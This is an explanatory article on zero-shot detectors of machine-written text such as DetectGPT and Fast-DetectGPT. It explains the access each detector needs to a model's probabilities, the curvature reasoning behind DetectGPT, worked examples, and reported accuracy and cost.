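# Why zero-shot detectors of machine-written text, such as DetectGPT, need the generator's probabilities

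## What is a zero-shot detector, and what counts as access to a model?

A zero-shot detector judges whether a language model wrote a passage by using the probabilities that a language model gives to the passage's words. Unlike most detectors, it needs no training on labelled examples of human and machine writing. The best known is DetectGPT, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2023. In its standard form, DetectGPT takes its probabilities from the model suspected of writing the passage, but the companies that run the most widely used models mostly don't release those probabilities.

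A language model can have two roles in such a test, and one model can fill both. The *generator* is the model that wrote the passage, or may have written it; it is often called the "source model" in papers. The *scoring model* supplies the probabilities. When the generator is closed or unknown, the tester has to score with a *stand-in model* (a "surrogate" or "proxy" in the papers) and hope that its probabilities resemble the generator's. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *kNNProxy* that this assumption rarely holds in the real world.

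### Scoring a sentence token by token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. *Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability*, a tutorial from the open-source software group rOpenSci, shows an example from the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. After the words "The apple doesn't fall far from the", the model gives "tree" a probability of 76%, "trees" just under 3% and "apple" a little over 1%. The ten most likely tokens account for about 85% of the total probability.

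Detectors use the logarithms of these probabilities, because a passage's probability is a product of many small numbers and logarithms turn the product into a sum. A *log-probability* of 0 means certainty, and the further it falls below 0, the less likely the token. Here is the whole proverb under GPT-2:

| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | none | none |
| apple | −10.9 | 0.002% |
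| doesn | −5.50 | 0.4% |
| 't | −0.0008 | 99.9% |
| fall | −3.60 | 2.7% |
| far | −2.91 | 5.4% |
| from | −0.745 | 47% |
| the | −0.207 | 81% |
| tree | −0.281 | 76% |
| . | −1.30 | 27% |

The first token has no score because nothing comes before it. Many words can follow "The", so "apple" has a probability of only about 1 in 54,000. Once the proverb is under way, its words are easy to predict, and their log-probabilities are close to zero. The nine log-probabilities add up to −25.4, which is the log-probability of the sentence given its first word.

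Longer texts have lower sums simply because they are longer, so many tests use an average instead. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $L$ is the number of scored tokens. For the proverb, the result is about 17, which means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The word "apple" alone contributes more than two fifths of the total, which helps explain why short passages are poor evidence.

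Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity than human text, meaning that a model can predict it more easily. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) attributes this to models concentrating on common patterns in their training data, while people write in a wider range of styles. The difference can appear even when a model other than the generator does the scoring. The benchmark study *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports lower perplexity for machine text when it is scored by old, small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. But human text can also have low perplexity if it is common in the training data. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) relays the observation that detectors often mistake passages of Shakespeare or the Bible for machine output because they appear so often in training data.

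*Entropy* measures something slightly different: how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, build a detector on the rises and falls of entropy along a text. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $i$, the entropy there is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P_i(v)\,\log P_i(v),$$

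a sum over every token in the vocabulary. The token that actually follows makes no difference to it. The unlikely tokens do, and by more than one might expect. In the distribution that ends in "tree", the ten likeliest tokens contribute about 0.6 to the entropy, and the long tail behind them at least 0.8. Someone who can see only the top ten is therefore missing more than half of the quantity.

### Zero-shot and trained detectors

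A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled examples. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned language models on millions of GPT-2 samples to detect GPT-2 text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls its problem zero-shot because the detector gets no samples of human or machine text to learn from. It uses an existing model to compute a statistic for a passage and compares that statistic with a threshold, which someone still has to choose.

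A zero-shot detector such as DetectGPT uses the probabilities from which a model generates text. This is different from asking a chatbot whether it wrote something, because the chatbot's answer is just more generated text. Tang and colleagues recount how an instructor at Texas A&M University pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them.

At a given threshold, the *true positive rate* is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that it flags. A more lenient threshold flags more texts, which raises both rates. Papers usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

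A detector with a high AUROC can still make many wrong accusations. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, tested a faster successor to DetectGPT on stories by ChatGPT and got an AUROC of 0.99. At a false positive rate of 1% the detector caught 87% of the machine stories, and at 10% it caught 98%. Suppose a school has 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and the same rates apply. At the 1% rate, the detector would catch 87 cheats and accuse 9 honest students, while at the 10% rate it would catch 98 cheats and accuse 90 honest students. Yang and colleagues point out that two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 can differ substantially for their users, which is why some researchers now report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

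The usual argument for zero-shot detection is that trained detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar material. Mitchell and colleagues compared the two kinds on text from GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2. On news articles, the larger of OpenAI's trained detectors had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.84 for DetectGPT. On answers to biomedical questions, the trained detector's score fell to 0.71 while DetectGPT's stayed at 0.84. In a separate test on German news, the trained detectors failed altogether. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained detectors, which had learned from GPT-2's English and not from GPT-3's, but detectors in use have to handle new generators and new subjects. The zero-shot approach is more flexible, but it needs a source of probabilities.

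### Levels of access

What a person can get out of a model ranges from everything to almost nothing. From most to least:

| What the user gets | What the user can compute from it |
|---|---|
| The parameters | Anything the model can compute, for any text; the user can also change how the model writes |
| The full next-token distribution at each position of a text | Log-probability, perplexity and entropy, and each token's rank among the alternatives |
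| Log-probabilities for a text the user supplies (*scoring access*) | Log-probability and perplexity, but not entropy |
| Top-K probabilities: those of only the K likeliest next tokens | Part of the distribution; a token outside the list has no value |
| Log-probabilities only for text the model itself generates | The model's confidence in its own output |
| Generated text alone | Comparisons of wording |

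A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them can run the model and obtain everything further down the table. For example, users of vLLM, a program for running models on one's own hardware, can set an option to −1 to get log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A commercial service keeps the parameters and returns only what its programming interface (API) allows.

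A service can combine the kinds of access in these rows, so the rows don't form a strict order. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses services that return, for each position in a submitted text, both the probability of the actual token and a short list of the most likely tokens. In the paper's example, the list after "President" begins with "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. If the text continues with a rare word instead, the service still reports that word's probability, which the list alone would leave out. For example, "apple" in the proverb, with a probability of one in 54,000, would be unlikely to appear in a list of five or even twenty tokens.

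Technical documentation uses "logprobs" for two kinds of access, so the difference that matters most for detection is easy to miss. Scoring access provides log-probabilities for a text the user supplies. Many services provide them only for text the model is generating. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes the second kind, in which the service returns the log-probabilities of the tokens the model chose for its output, along with up to 20 alternatives at each step.

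A zero-shot detector scores a text that already exists, so it needs the model's log-probabilities for the tokens of its input. Suppose a teacher submits a student's essay as a prompt to a service that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates. The teacher receives log-probabilities for the model's reply, which don't measure how likely the essay was. Asking the model to repeat the essay word for word does not help, because the log-probabilities would then measure how easily the model copies a text in front of it, and it copies human and machine prose about equally well. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, part of the documentation for TensorRT LLM, software for running models, lists separate settings for input tokens (`prompt_logprobs`) and generated tokens (`logprobs`).

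### Three meanings of "white-box"

Research papers seldom describe access in this much detail. They call a setting with more access "white-box" and one with less "black-box", but they differ on what the access is to.

Mitchell and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the detector can obtain the log-probability of a text under the generator (scoring access). They stress that this does not require access to the model's architecture or parameters. When they wrote, most public services, including GPT-3's, could score a text, but they named ChatGPT as an exception.

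Bao and colleagues' Fast-DetectGPT paper calls the setting white-box if the generator itself is available and helps to score the passage, and black-box if a stand-in model has to do the scoring. The definition does not depend on how much of the generator the detector can see.

A year later, Bao and colleagues' Glimpse paper defined the terms by access to the scoring model, whether or not that model generated the text. A method is white-box if it has full access to the scoring model and black-box if it has access only through an API. This reverses earlier labels. When Fast-DetectGPT uses GPT-Neo, a small open model, to judge GPT-4's text, the 2023 paper calls the test black-box because GPT-4 is inaccessible, while the 2024 paper, by the same lead author, calls the method white-box because GPT-Neo is fully open. DetectGPT becomes black-box, although its inventors described their main setting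 as white-box. The Glimpse paper notes that its definition differs from one based on access to the generator.

Other papers disagree mostly about whether "white-box" requires the parameters or only the probabilities. *DALD* (2024) requires the generator's output probabilities for each token, while *DPIC* (2023) also requires the weights, which make up most of a model's parameters. The survey by Yang and colleagues accepts either, and puts DetectGPT in the group that has only partial outputs. Papers also differ on what API access provides. *M4* (2023) equates it with having the generated text alone, whereas Glimpse depends on APIs that return probabilities, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls "gray box" access. Even plain perplexity is classified inconsistently. Tang and colleagues discuss it under black-box detection, while *LLM-Detector* (2024) puts it under white-box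 detection, which it says requires full access to the model.

*AuthentiGPT* (2023) falsely states that DetectGPT "requires access to the language model's parameters". A survey, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), similarly ties methods that use probability, perplexity and entropy to having the generator's "internal parameters" when the generator is known, although it accepts probability estimates from open models when the generator is unknown. Neither paper explains why. The most likely reason is that "white-box" is used for several kinds of access, and a reader who meets it in one paper gives it the meaning it has in another. *LLM-Detector* shows how easily these meanings are confused, since it first asks for full access and then describes the actual limitation of the statistical tests as needing the model's prediction distributions.

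Anyone who has a model's parameters can compute the log-probabilities that DetectGPT needs, but having the parameters is not necessary. Mitchell and colleagues ran DetectGPT on GPT-3 and on Jurassic-2 Jumbo, a model of similar size from AI21 Labs, through the two companies' APIs. Those APIs did not provide the full next-token distribution, which ruled out older tests that use entropy or token ranks. DetectGPT was unaffected because it only compares the log-probability of a passage with those of slightly reworded versions.

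## How does DetectGPT use the generator's probabilities?

A passage's log-probability depends on its subject and style as well as on who wrote it. A journalist's routine football report can be easier to predict than a machine's poem, so a test that uses only log-probability may misclassify both. DetectGPT instead compares each passage with slightly reworded copies. The copies have nearly the same subject, style and length, so a large difference in log-probability comes mostly from the exact choice of words.

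DetectGPT began with a guess about how models phrase things, which Eric Mitchell, then a graduate student at Stanford, explained in *Human Writer or AI?* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Even powerful models have small, arbitrary biases towards one phrasing of an idea over another. A model's own text is full of phrasings to which it assigns high probability, so rewording the text tends to lower that probability. Human writers don't share those biases, so rewording their text is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it.

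Mitchell and colleagues turned the guess into a hypothesis they could test. They measured the average drop in log-probability when a passage is reworded, which they call the *perturbation discrepancy*:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $\tilde{x}$ is a reworded version, $p$ is the generator's probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many rewordings. The hypothesis is that $d$ is positive for text from the generator and close to zero for human text.

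### The algorithm

| Step | Calls to the generator |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove random two-word spans, about 15% of the passage's words | None |
| 2. Fill the gaps with T5, a separate model, and repeat from step 1 until there are about 100 rewrites | None |
| 3. Get the log-probability of the original passage | 1 |
| 4. Get the log-probability of each rewrite | About 100 |
| 5. Subtract the mean of the rewrites' log-probabilities from the original's | None |
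| 6. Divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities | None |
| 7. Compare the result with a threshold | None |

T5 is an open model that Google trained to fill gaps in text. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close two libraries", and step 1 removes "on Tuesday". T5 might fill the gap with "last night" or "by a narrow margin". Its replacements usually make sense because it uses the rest of the passage as context, and they can be longer or shorter than the original words.

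The code that Mitchell and colleagues released removes 22 words from a 150-word passage, in 11 gaps with at least one untouched word between them. Every rewrite starts from the original passage with new random gaps. At the standard setting, a text of fewer than 14 words gets no gaps, so the method can't assess a single short sentence.

T5 needs no connection to the generator or information about which model is suspected, and the tester can run it on their own hardware. For a test on German news, DetectGPT used mT5, a multilingual version of T5, and kept the rest of the method the same.

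DetectGPT uses the generator in steps 3 and 4. It scores each rewrite in full, even though 85% of the words are unchanged, because a token's probability depends on everything before it. One new word near the beginning can therefore change the score of every later token. Bao and colleagues explain that this is why DetectGPT needs a new call to the scoring model for each rewrite.

The division in step 6 puts passages on a common scale. A drop of 12 is large if the rewrites' scores typically differ from one another by 3, but not if they differ by 30. Mitchell and colleagues found that dividing improved detection slightly and used it in their experiments.

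The last step is left to whoever uses the test, because the released code doesn't contain a recommended threshold.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and there are only four rewrites of each text to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Machine text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original | −210 | −260 |
| Log-probabilities of the rewrites | −220, −225, −218, −225 | −257, −264, −259, −262 |
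| Mean of the rewrites | −222 | −260.5 |
| Drop, $d$ | 12 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the rewrites | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Normalised score | 3.4 | 0.16 |

Every rewrite of the machine text has a lower log-probability than the original. Because these are logarithms, a drop of 12 means that the generator assigns the original wording about 160,000 times the probability of a typical rewrite. For the human text, two rewrites score higher than the original and two score lower, and the differences nearly cancel. Any threshold between 0.16 and 3.4 would separate the two texts.

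Plain log-probability would also have separated the texts in this example, because −210 is higher than −260. But if the human had written about something more predictable and the human text had also scored −210, plain log-probability could not have separated them. DetectGPT still could have, as long as the human text's rewrites also scored around −210.

The comparison should help less with famous texts. If a model has memorised a Bible verse, almost any rewording will make the verse less probable, and the drop will look like the drop for machine-written text.

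The released code differs from the calculation in the table in two ways. The table uses the usual standard deviation for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of rewrites, while the code divides by the full number. Dividing by the full number would raise the machine text's score from 3.4 to 3.9 here but makes almost no difference with 100 rewrites. The code also uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. For a text of 100 tokens, the drop of 12 would become 0.12, but the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the normalised score would stay about the same.

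### Why the method is about curvature

DetectGPT estimates the "probability curvature" in its paper's full title from the values of the probability function alone, so it does not need the model's parameters. The term may be another reason why some writers believe it does, because mathematicians define curvature with second derivatives, and a programmer would normally compute a language model's derivatives from its parameters.

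Take a function $f$ of one variable and compare its value at $x$ with its values a small distance $h$ to either side:

$$f''(x) \approx \frac{f(x+h) + f(x-h) - 2f(x)}{h^2}$$

At the top of a hill, both neighbours are lower, so the result is negative. On an even slope, one neighbour is higher and the other is lower by the same amount, so the result is zero. The formula needs only three values of $f$ and no derivative.

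With many variables, the second derivatives form a matrix, the *Hessian* $H$. The sum of its diagonal entries, its *trace*, adds up the curvature along every axis. Hutchinson's trace estimator is a way to find the trace from random steps. Draw a vector $z$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[z^\top H z\right]$$

This is because $z^\top H z$ is a sum of terms $H_{ij} z_i z_j$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, the term averages to zero, because $z_i$ and $z_j$ are independent and each has mean 0. When they are equal, the term averages to $H_{ii}$, because $z_i^2$ averages to 1. The average of $z^\top H z$ is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$.

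The quantity $z^\top H z$ is itself a second derivative, taken in the direction of $z$, so the formula for one variable applies to it. With a step size of 1,

$$z^\top H z \approx f(x+z) + f(x-z) - 2f(x)$$

If $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, then $f(x+z)$ and $f(x-z)$ have the same average. Taking the average of both sides and rearranging gives

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(x+z)\right] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

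The two sides agree for $f(x) = -x^2$ at $x = 0$. The second derivative is −2, so the right side is 1. With steps of +1 and −1, the left side is $0 - (-1)$, which is also 1.

If $f$ is the generator's log-probability and each random step is a rewording by T5, the left side becomes $d(x)$. A large positive $d(x)$ therefore suggests that the passage is near a local peak of the generator's log-probability, where the curvature is negative.

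This is an interpretation, not a proof, because text doesn't consist of points that you can shift by a vector. Mitchell and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a space of meanings where similar passages are close together and T5 takes small steps. Nobody has shown that T5's steps are symmetric, as the derivation assumes, and replacing 15% of the words isn't an especially small step, so the justification for the method has to come from experiments.

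The derivation helps explain why the rewrites have to be good. Random words in the gaps would make nearly any passage less probable, whether a human or a machine wrote it, so $d$ would be large for both. Mitchell and colleagues got poor results with random replacements, and larger versions of T5 generally gave better results than small ones.

### What the generator has to supply

Each call in steps 3 and 4 submits a text to the generator and gets back the text's log-probability. The tester therefore needs only scoring access and doesn't have to be able to generate text with the generator.

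The released code requests scores from OpenAI's models with three settings. It sets `max_tokens` to 0 so that the model generates nothing, `echo` to true so that the service returns the supplied text with its scores, and `logprobs` to 0 so that the service returns one score per token and none for alternative tokens. The code also puts a document separator before the passage so that the first token has something before it and gets a score too.

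Open models have no service to call, so the code loads the parameters and does the scoring on the tester's own hardware. It still computes the same kind of number, with the gradient calculations needed for training turned off. Any language model can produce log-probabilities, because training involves calculating the probability the model assigns to existing text. Mitchell told Stanford HAI that models therefore provide the number automatically.

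The best evidence that the probabilities are enough without the generator's parameters is an experiment on GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo, whose developers kept the parameters private. Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on 150 examples from each of three datasets, one of news articles, one of stories and one of answers to biomedical questions. Its average AUROC was 0.83. For GPT-3, the researchers' script used the largest version of T5 (11 billion parameters) and at most 75 rewrites.

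The researchers achieved an AUROC of 0.83 without access to either model's parameters. This is far better than guessing, but not good enough to accuse anyone of cheating.

### Results when the generator does the scoring

The main experiments used five open models: GPT-2, Meta's OPT, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The largest, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters. The human texts were news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Each model received the first 30 tokens of a human text and continued it. The researchers then cut the human and machine versions to the same number of words, so that a detector could not tell them apart by length or subject.

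When Mitchell and colleagues used the generator as the scoring model, DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia and 0.97 on stories. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot test.

Bao and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same five models and got nearly the same overall average, 0.955. A test based on plain log-probability averaged 0.87. But DetectGPT's results were worse for larger models, falling from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.94 for GPT-J and 0.89 for GPT-NeoX.

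Stanford HAI reported that DetectGPT identified the author correctly "95% of the time". The figure seems to be a misreading of the AUROC of 0.95. The share of articles that a test classifies correctly is usually lower than its AUROC. If there were equal numbers of human and machine articles, and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that about 88% of the articles were classified correctly at the best threshold.

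The experiments were also easier for the detector than classroom use would be. The 30-token prompt remained part of the text, so the scoring model had the same context as the generator. A teacher usually receives an essay without the prompt that produced it, so even the generator's own probabilities would differ somewhat from the ones it used to write the essay.

Students can also edit machine-written text, and each change may move it away from the peak that DetectGPT looks for. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers found that detection got worse with editing but still worked fairly well when less than 10–15% of the words had changed.

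DetectGPT has had more trouble with newer generators. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model*, tested it on Meta's LLaMA2 and on Vicuna, a chat model from the same family. Each model scored its own text, with 200 scorings per passage. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the AUROC was 0.71 for news, 0.53 for Wikipedia and 0.46 for stories, which is slightly worse than chance. For Vicuna at the same size, the figures were 0.95, 0.88 and 0.94.

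Later papers also found that DetectGPT's performance varies between generators. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) gives results for 12 open models, each scoring its own text. DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.93 for GPT-2 but only 0.65 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and 0.69 for Google's Gemma. Its average across the 12 models was 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of plain log-probability. In *SpecDetect* (2025), DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.975 for GPT-2, 0.71 for the same LLaMA2 model and 0.92 for Alibaba's more recent Qwen3. Both papers based their experimental design on the same earlier work, so their results aren't fully independent.

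One likely reason for the decline is that better models imitate human text more closely. Training a model only to predict text moves its output toward the distribution of human writing. If the match were perfect, no statistic could separate the model's output from human text, even for a tester with full access to the model. Training a model to be a helpful chatbot moves it away from that distribution, which would explain why Vicuna was easier to detect than LLaMA2.

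DetectGPT in its standard form needs the generator's probabilities, but they don't guarantee that it works. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens* lists an AUROC of 0.98 for plain log-probability and 0.70 for DetectGPT. The machine texts were evidently easy to recognise, and both tests used the same model's probabilities, so the weakness lay in DetectGPT's comparison of each text with its rewrites. Poor rewrites may be part of the problem. Miao and colleagues produced theirs with a smaller T5 than the original experiments used, and when they tried the larger one on GPT-2's text, detection improved substantially.

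### Limitations and cost

Mitchell and colleagues list as a limitation of DetectGPT that the tester must be able to obtain log-probabilities from the model in question. They add that even where an API provides them, each one costs money. DetectGPT also needs a model that can produce sensible rewrites, which they note may not exist for every kind of text. They suspect that T5 rewrote biomedical answers less well than news, and that this lowered DetectGPT's scores on those answers.

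More rewrites make DetectGPT more accurate, up to a point, but require more computation. In Miao and colleagues' experiments on news articles written by Vicuna, DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.85 with one rewrite to 0.93 with nine and 0.95 with 99. Another hundred rewrites did not improve it.

With 100 rewrites, a passage requires 101 scorings, which Miao and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for commercial models. According to a comment in the released code, OpenAI counted the tokens of an echoed text twice. Scoring a 200-token passage and 75 rewrites would therefore have used about 30,000 paid tokens, and a teacher checking 30 essays of that length would have paid for about 900,000.

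Running DetectGPT with an open model takes time. Bao and colleagues needed about 22 hours on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, to run it on news articles from the five original models. If they tested 500 human and 500 machine articles for each model, that is roughly 16 seconds per article.

Miao and colleagues reduce the number of calls to the generator. They score only a few rewrites with it and estimate the other scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from known ones and indicates how uncertain each prediction is. At each step, they score the rewrite whose prediction is least certain. On news articles by the smaller LLaMA2 model, three scorings gave an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for ordinary DetectGPT with 200. The "surrogate model" in their title is this Gaussian process, not a stand-in language model, so the method still needs the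 generator's probabilities for the rewrites it scores.

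## What do other zero-shot tests need from a model?

DetectGPT needs only the total log-probability that the generator assigns to each text it scores. Other zero-shot tests also use a model's probabilities, but many of them compare each token with the alternatives at that position. A service that reports only the actual token's probability can't support that comparison, even if its own model wrote the text.

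### Average log-probability

The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of the passage's tokens, and a high average suggests that a machine wrote it. Perplexity falls as this average rises, so a test that treats low perplexity as the sign of machine text ranks passages the same way and has the same AUROC.

The test works because people use unlikely words more often than models do. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) point out in *GLTR* that most systems generate text mainly from the most likely tokens, which seems to be necessary for fluent output.

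Scoring access is enough for this test, so Mitchell and colleagues could run it on GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo through the companies' APIs. The test's AUROC averaged 0.69, compared with DetectGPT's 0.83.

One weakness of perplexity tests is that the tester usually doesn't know the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "capybara problem", after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Given the prompt, the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are easy to predict in the answer. Without it they are surprising, and a perplexity test counts surprise as evidence of a human author. Human text can also look machine-written. The continuation "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3" has very low perplexity no matter who writes it.

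### Rank and log-rank

A token's *rank* is its position in the vocabulary when tokens are sorted from most to least likely to come next. A token with a probability of 1% may rank first if hundreds of words could plausibly come next, but it ranks second at best if another token has 98%. Its log-probability is the same in both cases, whereas its rank depends on how probable the other tokens are.

GLTR is a tool that shows these ranks to readers as colours. A word is green if it is among the model's ten most likely, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Using GPT-2 to score the text, Gehrmann and colleagues found that human text used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine text. A small classifier trained on the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability.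 Students' accuracy at telling human from machine text rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them.

A zero-shot rank test averages the tokens' ranks, and a low average suggests that a machine wrote the passage. A single rare word can dominate the result. In a passage of 200 tokens, one token with rank 20,000 adds 100 to the average. Taking the logarithm of each rank first reduces that contribution to about 0.05. This probably explains why log-rank does better than plain rank in the experiments by Mitchell and colleagues on five open models. Across news, Wikipedia and stories, the average AUROC was 0.80 for plain rank, 0.87 for log-probability and 0.90 for log-rank.

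A token's own probability sets an upper limit on its rank but isn't enough to work out the rank itself. If a token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, then $r$ tokens have a probability of at least $p$ each. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so $r$ is at most $1/p$. In the proverb about the apple and the tree, "tree" has a probability of 76% and must be the first choice. The word "fall", at 2.7%, could have any rank from 1 to about 37. For "apple", at one in 54,000, the limit is larger than GPT-2's entire vocabulary, so it doesn't narrow down the rank.

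A list of top-K probabilities gives the exact rank of every token on the list, but for any other token it shows only that the rank is greater than K. To rank every token, the tester needs either the full next-token distribution or a service that reports ranks. The APIs for GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 offered neither, so Mitchell and colleagues had to leave rank and log-rank out of their comparison on those models.

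### Entropy

An entropy test averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions in the passage.

Researchers have disagreed about whether low or high entropy indicates machine text. Gehrmann and colleagues expected low entropy, because machine text should lead the model into familiar contexts, where it gives most of the probability to a few next words. They note that a 2008 study, done when language models were much weaker, had found the opposite. Mitchell and colleagues later found that machine text had higher entropy more often than not, so they treated high entropy as the sign of a machine. Their entropy test had an AUROC of 0.57 for news and Wikipedia, and 0.38 for stories. Because 0.38 is below 0.5, low entropy would have been the better sign for stories.

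Much of the disagreement probably comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a generator favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1 it draws tokens with the probabilities the model gives them, and at lower temperatures it picks the most likely ones more often. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a test treating high entropy as the sign of a machine had an AUROC of 0.52 at temperature 1, 0.38 at 0.7 and 0.26 at 0.5. The GLTR study used GPT-2 texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 or from only the 40 most likely tokens, while Mitchell and colleagues mainly used a temperature of 1. A tester who doesn't know the generator's settings can't be sure whether high entropy points to a machine or a human.

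The entropy test needs the model's full next-token distribution, because entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary. That is more access than the average log-probability test needs, and the entropy test on its own is much less accurate.

### Combining log-probability and rank

DetectLLM is a pair of tests that use log-rank in different ways. The first, the log-likelihood log-rank ratio or *LRR*, divides one simple statistic by another:

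$$\text{LRR} = -\frac{\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_i \log r(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank. Because $r$ is at most $1/p$, the ratio is at least 1. It tends to be larger for machine text, and Su and colleagues suggest this is because machine and human texts differ more in log-rank than in log-probability. For example, suppose a machine text has an average negative log-probability of 2.0 and an average log-rank of 0.8, while a human text has 2.8 and 1.4. The machine text's log-rank is lower by a larger proportion than its negative log-probability, so its ratio is 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the human text.

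Su and colleagues tested LRR on seven open models, and each model scored its own text. On Wikipedia paragraphs, LRR's average AUROC was 0.89, against 0.81 for log-rank and 0.85 for DetectGPT with 50 rewrites. On news, DetectGPT was clearly better, at 0.93 against LRR's 0.86. LRR takes far less computation because it needs no rewrites.

The second test, the normalised perturbed log-rank or *NPR*, follows DetectGPT's procedure but replaces log-probability with log-rank. T5 rewrites the passage $n$ times, and the tester compares the rewrites' log-ranks with the original's:

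$$\text{NPR} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log r(\tilde{x}_k)}{\log r(x)}$$

Rewording a text usually raises its log-rank, especially if a machine wrote it, so a high ratio of reworded to original log-rank (NPR) suggests machine text. With 50 rewrites each, NPR was more accurate than DetectGPT by between 0.01 and 0.02 on average for each kind of text. On Wikipedia and stories, NPR with about 10 rewrites matched DetectGPT with about 100.

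Both tests need ranks, so scoring access is not enough. NPR needs ranks for every rewrite as well as for the original. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the providers of closed models such as GPT-3 may not supply these statistics.

### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT has to score every rewrite in full. Fast-DetectGPT avoids this by scoring alternatives at each position while leaving the earlier text unchanged.

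At the end of the proverb, for instance, GPT-2 could have continued with "trees" or "apple" instead of "tree". Fast-DetectGPT considers those alternatives, but when it moves on to the full stop, the context is still the original sentence ending in "tree". The difference is easiest to see in the formulas. If $\tilde{x}$ is an alternative text, DetectGPT uses its ordinary probability:

$$p(\tilde{x}) = \prod_j p(\tilde{x}_j \mid \tilde{x}_{<j})$$

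Fast-DetectGPT uses what Bao and colleagues call the *conditional probability function*:

$$p(\tilde{x} \mid x) = \prod_j p(\tilde{x}_j \mid x_{<j})$$

In the second formula, the probability of each alternative token depends on the tokens of the original passage $x$ that come before its position. The alternatives don't have to form a readable text together, because none is part of another's context. When $\tilde{x}$ is the passage itself, the function equals the passage's ordinary probability.

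The score measures how far the passage's log-probability lies above that of typical alternatives:

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean log-probability of the alternatives and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If the scoring model also supplies the alternatives, both follow directly from its next-token distributions:

$$\mu = \sum_j \mu_j, \qquad \mu_j = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p(v \mid x_{<j})$$

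$$\sigma^2 = \sum_j \left( \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<j}) \log^2 p(v \mid x_{<j}) - \mu_j^2 \right)$$

The inner sums run over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The variances add because the alternatives at different positions are independent.

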